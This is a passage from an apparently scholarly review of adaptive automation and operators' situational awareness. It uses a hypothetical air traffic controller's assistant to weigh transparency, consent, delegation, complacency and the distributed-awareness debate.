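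None of the five studies found that adaptive automation made awareness worse, but only two reported a clear gain. One of those relied on participants' ratings of their own awareness, and people can't report what they don't know they missed. De Visser and Parasuraman's study probably offers the strongest support. The students who took part had better awareness, lower workload and more confidence with adaptive help than with fixed help or none, but they didn't detect targets any better.

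In the 2009 experiment, people were more aware of the situation with either kind of automation than when they worked manually, and so were Cosenzo's students when their task load rose. These results count against the expectation that automation reduces awareness. In a short, busy task, help with one part seems to free enough attention for a person to understand the whole better.

Kaber and Endsley's 2003 dual-task experiment suggests why switching made so little difference to awareness. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while doing a second monitoring task. The automation ran at a low, intermediate or high level and switched on and off on a schedule. Awareness depended mostly on the level of automation and was best at intermediate levels, where person and machine shared the work. The switching mainly affected workload and performance on the second task. On this evidence, sharing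 the work with automation helps awareness more than taking turns with it.

Kaber and colleagues asked in 2005 which stage of the work to automate. Students cleared simulated aircraft for landing and monitored a gauge when they had time. When their gauge monitoring slipped, a sign of high workload, the system automated one stage of the landing task. Performance was better when the system gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions.

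An earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates this advice. Thirty people worked with various levels of automation, some of which failed. Automating actions helped them most in normal operation, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered worse after a failure. Awareness was higher when the machine chose between options, which is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people understand less when they stop deciding. For actions, at least, designers face a conflict because the automation that helps most in normal operation also removes the involvement people need when it fails. Adaptive automation might resolve this by returning the actions to people when work is less busy, but neither study tested that.

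### The cost of switching

Changing who does what can itself interrupt the person. In 2011, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues followed up Cosenzo's experiment with similar tasks. Higher levels of automation helped whether the workload was light or heavy, but switching between levels hurt performance when the workload was heavy. They attributed the harm to the switches distracting people who were already busy. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, that coordinating with a machine tends to take more work just as trouble grows, would predict the same result.

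Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) tested whether changes in automation disrupt people playing the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. The automation showed where the block would land. In some trials this help appeared or disappeared partway through, and either change disrupted players' mental rotation. When the game was hard, however, players did better if the help appeared than if it disappeared, and when the game was easy the reverse was true. An adaptive system would likewise add help when the game was hard and remove it when the game was easy. The experiment changed the help on a schedule, so it may overstate how much well-timed changes disrupt players.

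Timing also matters less if the automation helps with the wrong task. Taylor and colleagues had sixty undergraduates drive a robot along a route, look for armed people in its video feed and watch a map for changes. The map task became harder and easier at regular intervals. About half of the students got a sound alert for map changes, and the rest got automatic driving, although driving was the easy part. Among students with the alert, workload was lower when the alert was on only in the hard periods than when it was always on. Among those with automatic driving, the adaptive version increased workload.

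This result may favour partner adaptation, because a machine that has learned which task gives a person trouble can help with that task, while one that detects only that she is busy may not help where she needs it. The controller's assistant would at least be helping with the conflicts that the controller finds difficult.

### A favourable summary and a mixed record

O'Hara and Higgins say that adaptive automation generally improved performance and people's understanding of the automation, and that limited evidence showed it helped people recognise and recover from failures. The evidence they cite is weaker than their summary. They count the 2009 experiment as support for better awareness, although adaptive and fixed automation did not differ on that measure. Their claim about failures rests on the ten minutes of manual control in the 1996 experiment. Their claim about understanding draws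 partly on Ryser's 2003 study of trainees in a simulated chemical plant. Trainees who practised at varying levels of automation understood its role better than those who practised mainly at one level, but the level never changed while they were working.

Other favourable experiments had no fixed-automation group. Wilson and Russell (2007) found that help triggered by brain, heart and eye signals improved performance by 50% in a drone task, but they compared it only with no help, so constant help might have worked as well. Sebok and colleagues (2003) used a better comparison. Their participants tracked a moving target and got help when their brain activity indicated a high workload. They performed better than a yoked control group, which got the same help at the same times regardless of its own workload. This is good evidence that timing help to the person can improve performance, but Sebok's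 team measured only tracking and workload, not awareness.

O'Hara and Higgins point out most of these problems themselves. They conclude that some studies found better awareness and others did not, and that many did not specify whether they had measured awareness of the situation, of the automation or of both. They add that most participants were students with little training, working on simple desktop simulations. The systems they found in the nuclear industry all waited for an operator's command before changing the level of automation.

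Recent reviews have estimated the benefit but have not settled the question. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, searched for studies from 2000 onward, which excluded the 1996 experiment, and pooled 35 of them. On safety-related outcomes, which included failure handling and measures of awareness, adaptive automation had an average advantage of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of the people without it (interval 52% to 71%).

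The people "without it" included some who had fixed automation and some who had none, and the adaptive systems included some that people, rather than the machine, switched. We therefore can't tell from the average how much better it is for a machine to adapt than to give the same help all the time. The evidence on skills is even thinner, since only two of the studies had people do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support. Contrary to what supporters expect, the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, because people had practised less.

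Many researchers have studied how to sense workload from physiological signals, but few have tested the full cycle of sensing and adapting. Of the 75 studies of workload monitoring that Das and colleagues reviewed, 64 proposed a system that would respond to workload in real time, but only seven tested one with people. Several of those seven studies reported lower workload and better performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a broader meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that awareness was most strongly associated with the type of task. This may be one reason similar systems produce different results.

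The 2025 Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues improved on the student samples by testing 24 qualified aviators. All of them used adaptive automation, so the results compare ways of handing over control, not adaptive with fixed automation. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026), Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues were still working out what such a system would need to do.

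### Giving work back and taking it away

Even if the supporters are right, their evidence is about machines that return work to the person, whereas the controller's assistant keeps it. Suppose her sector produces four climbing conflicts an hour, and she works for six hours, one of which is a rush. An assistant that responds to her workload would handle the four conflicts in the rush and leave her the other twenty, while her assistant, which compensates for her weakness, would handle all twenty-four.

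The compensating assistant resolves each conflict before she would have noticed it, so her record can't show whether she has become faster. Its estimate of her weakness stays where it was when it started helping, even if she has improved enough for it to stop.

Performance triggers fall somewhere between these two cases. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the task back when they monitored the engines badly, while Calhoun's participants got more automation when they did badly. Under Calhoun's rule, someone who was persistently weak at a task could spend most of her time with more automation, which is close to what the controller's assistant does. Johnson found that performance triggers also produced the smallest and least consistent gains, while triggers based on the person's state, such as workload, produced the largest.

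O'Hara and Higgins suspected that awareness may improve when a person and a machine share tasks but may fall for tasks the machine does alone. The assistant handles climbing conflicts alone, and it acts without her consent. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that designers of military cockpit aids meant to allow action without consent only when a failure to act would have immediate, dire consequences.

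Returning work to the controller isn't a complete safeguard either. If an assistant takes the climbing conflicts in every rush, she handles them only when traffic is light. If it then fails in a rush, she has to handle them under pressure without recent practice in those conditions. Most of the experiments were short, so they provide little evidence of how well months of practice in light traffic would prepare her for that.

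A designer could instead use the assistant's profile of the controller to give her practice. The profile shows that she is slow to spot conflicts involving climbing aircraft, so the assistant could leave some of these for her to find during quiet hours, step in only if she is about to miss one, and record whether she gets faster.

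## The case for adaptation that people can see and direct

An assistant that left the controller some conflicts for practice would still be choosing them without telling her. Researchers who take the third position object more to the secrecy than to the adaptation. They think a machine can take over much of someone's work, and even learn where she is weak, without her losing much awareness, provided she can see what it is doing and has a say in it. These conditions are separate, since an assistant could announce every instruction without letting her change any, or follow her orders exactly without showing her what it was doing.

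### An autopilot and a first officer

The argument for visibility owes a lot to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he agreed that people who supervise automation lose touch with the task, but he blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. China Airlines 006 was one of his three cases, but the other two better separate the effects of feedback from those of automation.

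One of them involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and the captain died. When the first officer remarked that the approach was too low, the captain didn't answer. He may already have been dead from a heart attack. The first officer didn't find the silence odd, because the captain was the president of the airline, had just hired him, often flew low and hardly ever answered anyone. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

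In the other case, an airliner at 35,000 feet was leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot countered the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel, and neither pilot noticed. The second officer, watching the fuel gauges, mentioned that one tank was draining when it shouldn't have been. He didn't know why, but his remark made the captain look around the cockpit and see that the wheel was off centre. When the captain had the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

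Norman then asked his readers to imagine a captain who hands the flying either to the autopilot or to the first officer. From the captain's seat, the task is automated either way. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates and the crew notices only by chance, whereas the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain gives up the same work in both cases, so giving it up can't explain why only the autopilot leaves him uninformed.

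This is a thought experiment, and it makes human crews look better than they are, as the Cape Cod crash shows. Norman also had some evidence that showing people information isn't enough. He took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a simulator, and the second officer, who had read the report of the original incident, still didn't notice the position of the wheel. By Norman's standard, the list of instructions that the controller's assistant keeps would not count as adequate feedback either.

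Norman thought it was understandable that designers left feedback out, since the automation works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that holds a course is finished once it does. He thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual. But nobody knew how to do this for problems the designers hadn't foreseen, or how to mention them without sounding like a back-seat driver. A language model can now word such a remark easily, but deciding whether it is worth an interruption is still difficult.

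### What the assistant would have to show

The US Army report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) turned the demand for visibility into a model whose three levels resemble Endsley's levels of awareness. The table applies them to one of the controller's climbing conflicts.

| Level | What the machine shows | What the controller would see |
|---|---|---|
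| 1 | Its current actions and plans | The assistant is holding the climbing aircraft at 31,000 feet until the other one has passed. |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The two would have come too close in four minutes, and she usually notices such pairs late. |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects | The climb can resume in three minutes, but the delay will bring the aircraft near a third one. |

Half of the second row has no equivalent in older machines. An autopilot could have explained its actions fully without describing the captain. The controller's assistant acts partly on what it has inferred about her, and a display could explain the traffic well while leaving that out. She would then understand why the aircraft had stopped climbing but not know that she tends to spot these conflicts late.

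In a later summary of simulation experiments, Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that people consistently performed better as the machines became more transparent, and saw them as more trustworthy. Neither result shows that people knew more about the situation.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) came closer to testing that. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path. They gave an initial answer, saw a computer's verdict, and then made a final decision. Some participants saw only charts describing the path. Others first saw where the navigation satellites and dust storms were and how steeply the probe would enter the atmosphere, and some of these also answered questions about what they saw. The experiment ran twice, with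 90 people each time. The computer was always right in the first run and right 60% of the time in the second.

People who got the context first made better judgements, both before and after they saw the computer's verdict, and were better at telling when it would be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues counted this as better shared awareness. They inferred it largely from whether people's judgements matched the computer's, which doesn't quite test what people knew, and participants had no time limit. The helpful displays showed the state of the world, not how the computer reasoned. That fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that comprehension suffers when people stop working through the information themselves. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, likewise found that descriptive explanations helped people more than prescriptive ones.

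If so, the controller might learn more from seeing a highlighted pair of aircraft a few seconds before the solution appears than from a full account of the solution afterwards. The wait would slow her down on every conflict.

### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

People commonly hold authority over a machine in one of two ways. Under *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under *management by exception*, it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. These are steps 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, which Prinzel reproduces, so both would give the controller more say than she has now.

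Consent and exception differ most when she doesn't respond. Asking for her consent protects her awareness but puts the traffic at risk, because if she is too busy to answer, the climbing aircraft keeps climbing and the conflict gets worse. If the assistant instead acts unless she objects, it resolves the conflict even when she is too busy to respond, but she may never find out about it.

In 2016, O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, and found its designers planning automation that would ask for operators' consent. It would monitor the concentration of boron, which slows the nuclear reaction, and when necessary recommend a change that the operator could accept, modify or reject. To start the reactor, the automation would run through several sequences of steps, and operators would check the result of each sequence before starting the next.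 This requires far fewer approvals than asking about every step.

In an air traffic experiment, *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022), 18 students and staff of a Dutch university directed simulated aircraft. The system counted a mistake whenever a participant's instruction created a new conflict. After one, two or three mistakes, depending on the condition, it highlighted the aircraft involved and began to offer solutions to conflicts. It used management by exception, carrying out each solution after 15 seconds unless the participant rejected it. Participants could therefore see the help and refuse it. The help responded to their own errors, though not to a lasting profile of them.

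When the system stepped in after a single mistake, participants created fewer new conflicts and had fewer alerts about aircraft on course to come too close. They accepted about 85% of the advice, but they were more frustrated and didn't rate their workload as significantly lower. They often complained that the advice interfered with their own plans. Some had knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, meaning to turn one later, and the system had no way to detect that intention. IJtsma and colleagues concluded that it would be better for such systems to help people put information together and leave the decisions to them. The study did not measure awareness.

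The controller's assistant could make the same error on a larger scale. Experienced controllers sometimes spot a conflict and deliberately wait to see how it develops, especially when they aren't busy. A log of her actions would show little difference between waiting on purpose and noticing late. If the assistant's profile of her wrongly records this strategy as a weakness, she is the person best placed to correct it, but only if she can see the profile.

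### Calling a play

When people can only approve or veto a change, the machine still decides when to propose it. In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people instead delegate to automation much as a supervisor delegates to a trained subordinate. In their *delegation interfaces*, a person calls a named "play", as in American football, and the automation carries out the play's steps. The person can also add limits or take over a step.

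The controller might set up a play called "hold climbers". The assistant would then hold climbing aircraft below crossing traffic until the paths were clear, never turn an aircraft, and report when each climb resumed. She would call the play before a rush and cancel it afterwards. She would know roughly what the assistant was doing because she had told it to.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an interface of this kind that the US Air Force built for drones. A pilot could fly by hand, bend a line on the map to set the path ahead, or speak the name of a play. Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration found it promising.

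In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2010), summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, students controlled three simulated drones. They tracked targets best when they could choose among manual control, partly automated scripts and full autonomy, less well with fewer options, and worst with manual control alone. This may only show that automation helps, since nobody had automation without a choice of control mode. When something happened that the automation couldn't deal with, the students took over the affected part by hand and automated more of the rest, as supporters of delegation would hope. But the students with more options did not handle the event significantly better.

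In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues made the more useful comparison between changes that people command and changes that the machine makes. Students supervised several simulated vehicles while doing other tasks, including analysing images. In some trials, the system raised or lowered the automation of the image task according to how well the students were doing. In others, the students could change it themselves at any time. O'Hara and Higgins report that commanding the changes improved the students' performance and confidence but increased their workload.

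Ruff and Calhoun, who worked on the study, describe the gain more modestly. People got slightly better at spotting changes, which was a different task, and took slightly longer over the images. They suggest that the act of delegating keeps people alert to unexpected events. Spotting changes is closer to awareness than most performance measures are, so this mildly supports the third position. People also used their authority differently. The most extraverted participants tended to choose the setting that let the machine act unless they vetoed it, while the less extraverted chose the one that required their consent, so some people who are free to choose how involved to be will choose little involvement.

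Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, tried to combine changes made by the system with changes made by the user. Students moved a simulated robotic arm with automated help in avoiding collisions and following a path. In the hybrid version, the system chose the level of help and the student could override it. In routine scenarios, the hybrid improved performance and reduced workload, and students preferred it to fixed help and to help that only the machine adjusted. They also said they preferred commanding changes themselves to having the system make them, because they felt more in control and unexpected changes had sometimes confused them.

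That confusion supports the third position. The performance result supports it less, because Li and colleagues attribute the hybrid's advantage mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation, which the right to override the machine did not prevent. High levels of automation tend to make failures harder to handle.

### When people are busy, unaware or used to saying yes

Informing people and asking their permission both take their attention. According to Woods and Sarter's escalation principle, these demands will be heaviest when people have the least attention to spare. Sometimes there is no time to ask. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) compared three kinds of help for drivers about to steer into a passing car. A warning and a stiffer steering wheel worked about equally well. A system that overrode the driver and steered to safety prevented collisions best, though drivers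 liked it least.

One reply is to put the information somewhere people can look when they choose. Ruff and Calhoun had people supervise four simulated vehicles with or without a timeline of what each vehicle was doing and would do next. With the timeline, people did better on all twelve types of task, significantly on eight, including some that didn't involve the timeline. The researchers interpreted the gains on those other tasks as a sign that the timeline had reduced workload and improved awareness, and participants' own opinions supported this. That is still indirect evidence of what people knew. A summary at the end of each rush would interrupt even less. It would tell the controller what had happened to aircraft still in her sector, but it would come too late if the assistant failed during the rush.

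Another reply is to notify people only when something passes a threshold. Norman suggested that the autopilot in the fuel leak could have alerted the crew once it was compensating more than it had been when they switched it on. The controller's assistant could skip notices about the 24 climbing conflicts of a normal day and alert her when the number reached 35. But Norman also complained about cockpits full of instruments that each sounded an alarm at a single threshold, so such notices would have to be few.

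People may also fail to ask for help when they need it. William Rouse argued in 1988, in a passage Prinzel quotes, that the machine will often have to start the change because the person who needs help is already overloaded. The controller doesn't know that she is slow to spot climbing conflicts, so she wouldn't think to create a play for them. The assistant would have to tell her first, preferably in a quiet hour rather than during a rush. She could then decide whether she wanted help, practice or neither.

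Approval can become a habit, too. If the assistant asked her to approve all 24 solutions in a shift and one in a hundred was bad, she would see a bad one about every four shifts, after approving roughly a hundred good ones. In one of the Air Force experiments, people working with a highly automated route planner missed an error that came after a run of reliable trials. In another, people took longer to plan routes when automation was high because they were checking its imperfect suggestions. So approval offers little protection unless people take the time to check each suggestion. People who approve the actions of AI agents face the same problem. Norman later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to be complacent.

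A standing agreement avoids some of this by replacing many small approvals with one considered decision, but people have to remember what they agreed to. Ruff and Calhoun found that people worked better when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. They think the mixture made people lose track of which setting was on. The controller's assistant also automates some tasks more than others, and a set of plays she had tailored to herself might do the same.

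Preparing people to work with a machine partner has had mixed results. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people, most of them regular gamers, fly a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another flown by an AI. One group read a six-page document on how the AI made decisions and what it was good at. Another had a practice round with the AI, and a third learned only how to give it commands. During the four rounds that followed, the researchers used freeze probes, pausing the game at intervals to ask where both aircraft were and how much damage they had taken.

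The two prepared groups worked out a sensible division of labour sooner, with the AI's sturdier aircraft doing the dangerous job of identifying weapons. But all three groups had similar awareness and game scores. Preparation seems to have improved people's mental models of the AI, or at least their use of it, but not their grasp of the situation at a given moment. Seven participants used their authority over the AI to steer its aircraft so closely that they neglected their own.

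The AI in that experiment followed fixed rules, so what people had learned about it from reading or practice stayed accurate. If an assistant kept learning about the controller, its documentation would go out of date, and she would need a new briefing each time it changed what it did for her.

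## The case that lost awareness is the wrong worry

Supporters of briefings, consent and better-timed help all assume that it matters whether the controller knows her traffic. Other researchers doubt this, for largely unrelated reasons. Some think the phrase "lost awareness" explains nothing, and others think awareness belongs to the whole team, so one member can know less without harm. Others have looked for the predicted loss among professionals in realistic conditions and not found it.

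### Is "lost awareness" an explanation?

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that blaming an accident on lost situational awareness can be circular. If an investigator infers that a pilot lost awareness because she flew into a hillside, he can't then use the lost awareness to explain the crash. Flach called awareness, as a cause, "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer", but he accepted it as a description of something researchers should go on to explain.

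Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized such concepts more broadly, with complacency as their main example. They called them folk models, meaning everyday explanations that pass for scientific ones. Saying that an operator missed a signal because she was complacent only swaps one label for another, when a researcher could have measured something specific, such as how often she looked at the display. The explanation is also hard to refute, because whether she was complacent is judged by whether she missed the signal. And people easily stretch such a loose concept to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study what people do and speculate less about their states of mind.

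The wording has consequences outside research. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) reports that 85% of the Australian accident investigator's reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situational awareness. It also describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. In hindsight, anyone can find some fact that the operator didn't have in mind. If the controller's assistant failed and two aircraft came too close, an investigator could truthfully write that she had lost awareness of them. The investigator would then be blaming her for lacking information that the assistant's designers had chosen not to give her.

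Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more precise objection to the concept of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their argument that calling someone complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with other work to do can't watch one machine all the time, so she will miss some signals however sensibly she divides her attention. To show that she is complacent, a researcher first needs a standard for how often she should check the machine.

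A simple standard weighs the cost of checking against the cost of finding errors late. Suppose it takes the controller 10 seconds to check the assistant's list, and she spots any bad instruction on it. The assistant issues four instructions an hour, of which one in a hundred is bad, so a bad one appears every 1,500 minutes on average. Suppose also that each minute a bad instruction goes unnoticed does as much harm as 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) of lost attention. If she checks every *T* minutes, a bad instruction waits *T*/2 minutes on average, and the total cost per minute of work, in seconds of attention, is

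10/*T* + 1,200 × (*T*/2) / 1,500.

The table's second column gives this cost for four intervals. The third column shows what it would be with a better assistant that gets only one instruction in 400 wrong.

| Time between checks | Cost if 1 in 100 is bad | Cost if 1 in 400 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 minutes | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 minutes | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 minutes | 8.5 | 2.5 |

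The best interval between checks is five minutes with the first assistant and ten with the second. A controller who checks both every ten minutes is therefore complacent about the first but checks the second as often as she should. If a bad instruction becomes dangerous after four minutes, even a controller who checks the first assistant every five minutes will catch one in five bad instructions too late, so a missed error doesn't show that she was checking too little.

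Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson worked out a standard of this kind for a flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). When they applied it to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But these people became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, unlike in the controller's example, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. So whether people are judged complacent can depend on how the researcher models the task.

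Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the folk-model charge in 2008. They argued that a large body of experiments supports situational awareness, mental workload and trust as scientific concepts, that these concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence can refute claims about them. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can build computer models of them.

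Researchers can answer the charge of circularity by measuring awareness separately from the outcome, as Endsley and Kiris did by asking participants questions. Such measurements can also show that the theory is wrong. In some experiments on adaptive automation, people were more aware with a machine's help than without it, which researchers could not have discovered if "low awareness" were just another name for a bad result. The charge is harder to answer for accident reports, because investigators usually have no measurement of awareness from before the accident.

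Researchers still disagree about the critique. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, say that Parasuraman and colleagues "thoroughly debunked" it. They cite Endsley's own review of 243 studies, in which objective measures of awareness usually predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. However, a meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues found a weaker link.

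A reader who agrees with Dekker and Hollnagel can still ask whether the assistant harms the controller, as long as the question is about performance. For example, the reader could ask how long the controller takes to look at a climbing aircraft, or to act once the assistant stops.

### Awareness as a property of the team

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues think that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and machines, and that most researchers look for it in the wrong place. They set out this theory, called *distributed situational awareness*, in 2006. As Gao and colleagues explain it, the members of such a system have different goals and tasks, so they don't need the same picture of the situation. Their pictures only need to be compatible, and each member has to give the others the information they need in a form they can understand. In the theory, these exchanges are called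 transactions.

Suppose the assistant is holding a climbing aircraft at 31,000 feet for three minutes, and the controller doesn't know. A nearby aircraft asks her for permission to descend to 31,000 feet. As she starts to enter the instruction, the assistant tells her that the level is occupied and when it will be free, so she delays the descent. Neither of them knew everything about the situation, but she got the information she needed in time. If only three of the 24 climbing conflicts in a shift affect her own plans, three messages could replace 24. She would know less about the climbing aircraft than before, but could give more attention to other tasks.

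Endsley's definition of team awareness also lets members know different things, but the distributed theory goes further and includes information held by machines and displays. In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), Salmon, Guy Walker and Stanton used the theory to answer Dekker, arguing that systems lose awareness, not people. On this view, the autopilot of China Airlines 006 and the position of its control wheel already carried the crucial information, and the system failed because nothing brought it to the captain's attention. That explanation is less useful to a prosecutor than one that says the captain lost awareness.

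Gao and colleagues find the theory well suited to AI teammates, which are partly tools and partly partners. But the theory gives little support to silent compensation. The assistant in the last example tells the controller when its work affects theirs. The one in this report's opening example only adds a line to a list, which makes it a poor team member by the theory's standard, even if the controller could safely know less.

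A more talkative assistant would still need to know what the controller is about to do in order to judge when to speak. The system in IJtsma and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect people's plans. An assistant with the same limitation would interrupt her about things she had already planned for and stay silent about things she needed to know. If it had misread the traffic, it would have no correct information to pass on.

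Boeing misjudged what pilots needed to know about the 737 MAX. It added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, partly to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Boeing had not told pilots or airlines about the software before the first of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software. *The ironies of human factors* argues that the secrecy denied pilots the chance to develop the skills they would need when the software surprised them. A message at the moment of failure would not have replaced that preparation.

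When a machine fails completely, any information that only it held is lost. If the assistant has five aircraft on hold when it fails, the controller must work out from the radar which aircraft they are, why they are there and which will become dangerous first. A backup display could preserve the list, but she would still need time to understand it. The National Academies add that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking. Even clear information about the machine helps only after something has drawn their attention to it.

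It can be efficient for the controller to hold a smaller share of the awareness, as long as the machine is working and can judge what she needs. How much more she should know as a backup depends on how often the machine fails at either and how much time she has to catch up.

### Does the loss show up in real control rooms?

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that more automation helped people until the automation failed. It also reduced their workload and their awareness of the situation. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect because "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" (*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, 2021).

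Onnasch and colleagues also found that the harm was most likely once a machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The controller's assistant both chooses the solution and carries it out. The National Academies similarly concluded from this research that AI which handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting, puts people furthest out of the loop.

But the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators doing complex work. Greg Jamieson and the psychologist Gyrd Skraaning had spent years on that kind of research. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, researchers had been testing automation in a realistic control-room simulator since at least 1997. The work left the two of them disillusioned, as reflected in the title of a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

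Jamieson and Skraaning made their wider complaint that year in a reply to David Kaber, who had defended ranking systems by their level of automation. They doubted that the existing data could guide decisions about complex workplaces, and asked why design advice was still tied to a model that might not predict much. They preferred to build prototypes and test them with operators in realistic conditions.

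Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The effect is a predicted trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. Expert operators carried out realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off.

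Experts might escape a problem that affects novices. A student who has used a simulation for an hour has little to fall back on when its automation fails. An experienced operator has a detailed mental model of the plant, written procedures, alarms and colleagues, and may be able to reconstruct the situation even if she wasn't following every step. If so, laboratory experiments would exaggerate the loss of awareness in real work.

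Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment couldn't support such a broad conclusion. ("DOA" is degree of automation.) They objected to the kind of automation it used and to how it assessed awareness. They also pointed out that it didn't measure routine performance, so it is hard to tell whether operators traded routine performance for anything. They thought that the study might have been too small to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect.

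The objection about sample size matters a great deal because expert operators are scarce and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Finding no effect is strong evidence only if the study would probably have detected one large enough to worry about. But supporters of the lumberjack effect also need more evidence. If the effect is as general as they think, someone should be able to show it with qualified people in a realistic plant, which 18 mostly simple experiments can't do.

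Findings from nuclear operators also may not fully apply to the controller. Nuclear operators work in crews, and many of the processes they supervise leave time to diagnose a fault, whereas she may have only a few minutes before two aircraft come too close. They train on automation that works the same way for every crew, and no one in this dispute tested a machine that had learned one operator's weaknesses. The Halden result is therefore a reason to doubt that an experienced controller's loss must be large, but it doesn't show that the loss would be small.

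### When the machine is better at the job

Even if the controller does lose awareness, the loss might be worth accepting if the assistant is much better than she is at resolving climbing conflicts. Suppose it prevents six close calls a year that she would have caused by noticing late, but breaks down three times a year, and each time her rustiness adds a 10% chance of a close call. On average, the assistant then prevents six close calls a year and adds 0.3. Unless a close call during a breakdown is at least 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the assistant makes the sector safer overall.

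These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it applies to some existing machines. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground. The National Academies report that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. A pilot seconds from the ground has either lost track of the danger or can't respond to it, and withholding the rescue to preserve her awareness would make no sense.

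A good safety record doesn't show what the person needs to know, however, because she may have duties that the record doesn't measure. O'Hara and Higgins argue that highly automated nuclear plants still need people because some decisions have such serious consequences that a person should be involved, designers don't anticipate every event, and people are the last line of defence when automation fails. The controller has similar duties, which require different kinds of knowledge at different times.

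| Duty | What the controller has to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising an action | What it will do and which other aircraft it affects | Before it happens |
| Handling unforeseen events | What the traffic is doing and what would be normal | Throughout the shift |
| Taking over | What the assistant has changed and what it has left unfinished | Within seconds or minutes |
| Correcting the assistant | What it has inferred about her, and whether that is right | Between shifts |
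| Answering for the result | What happened and what she could have done about it | Afterwards |

A good log would be enough for her to correct the assistant, and would help her a lot to account for what happened. It would help much less when she has to take over, because she has no time to read it. It would be moderately useful when she authorises an action, since she can study a proposal before approving it, but only if the traffic allows.

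Better records also don't settle whether it is fair to hold her responsible for the result. If her employer holds her responsible for climbing conflicts, it has to give her a realistic chance to know about them and intervene. Otherwise she will be in the position Dekker describes, blamed for not knowing something that the system kept from her.

An organisation can also remove a duty instead of helping someone perform it. Endsley and Sasangohar point to Waymo, which skipped partly automated cars and concentrated on full automation because people have difficulty supervising machines. Its passengers don't have to watch the road, so they can lose track of the traffic without harm. An air traffic centre could likewise assign the climbing conflicts entirely to the assistant, with another system or a dedicated colleague ready to take over. The controller would then need to know only how those aircraft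 affected the rest of her traffic.

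## Do people withdraw effort when a partner compensates for them?

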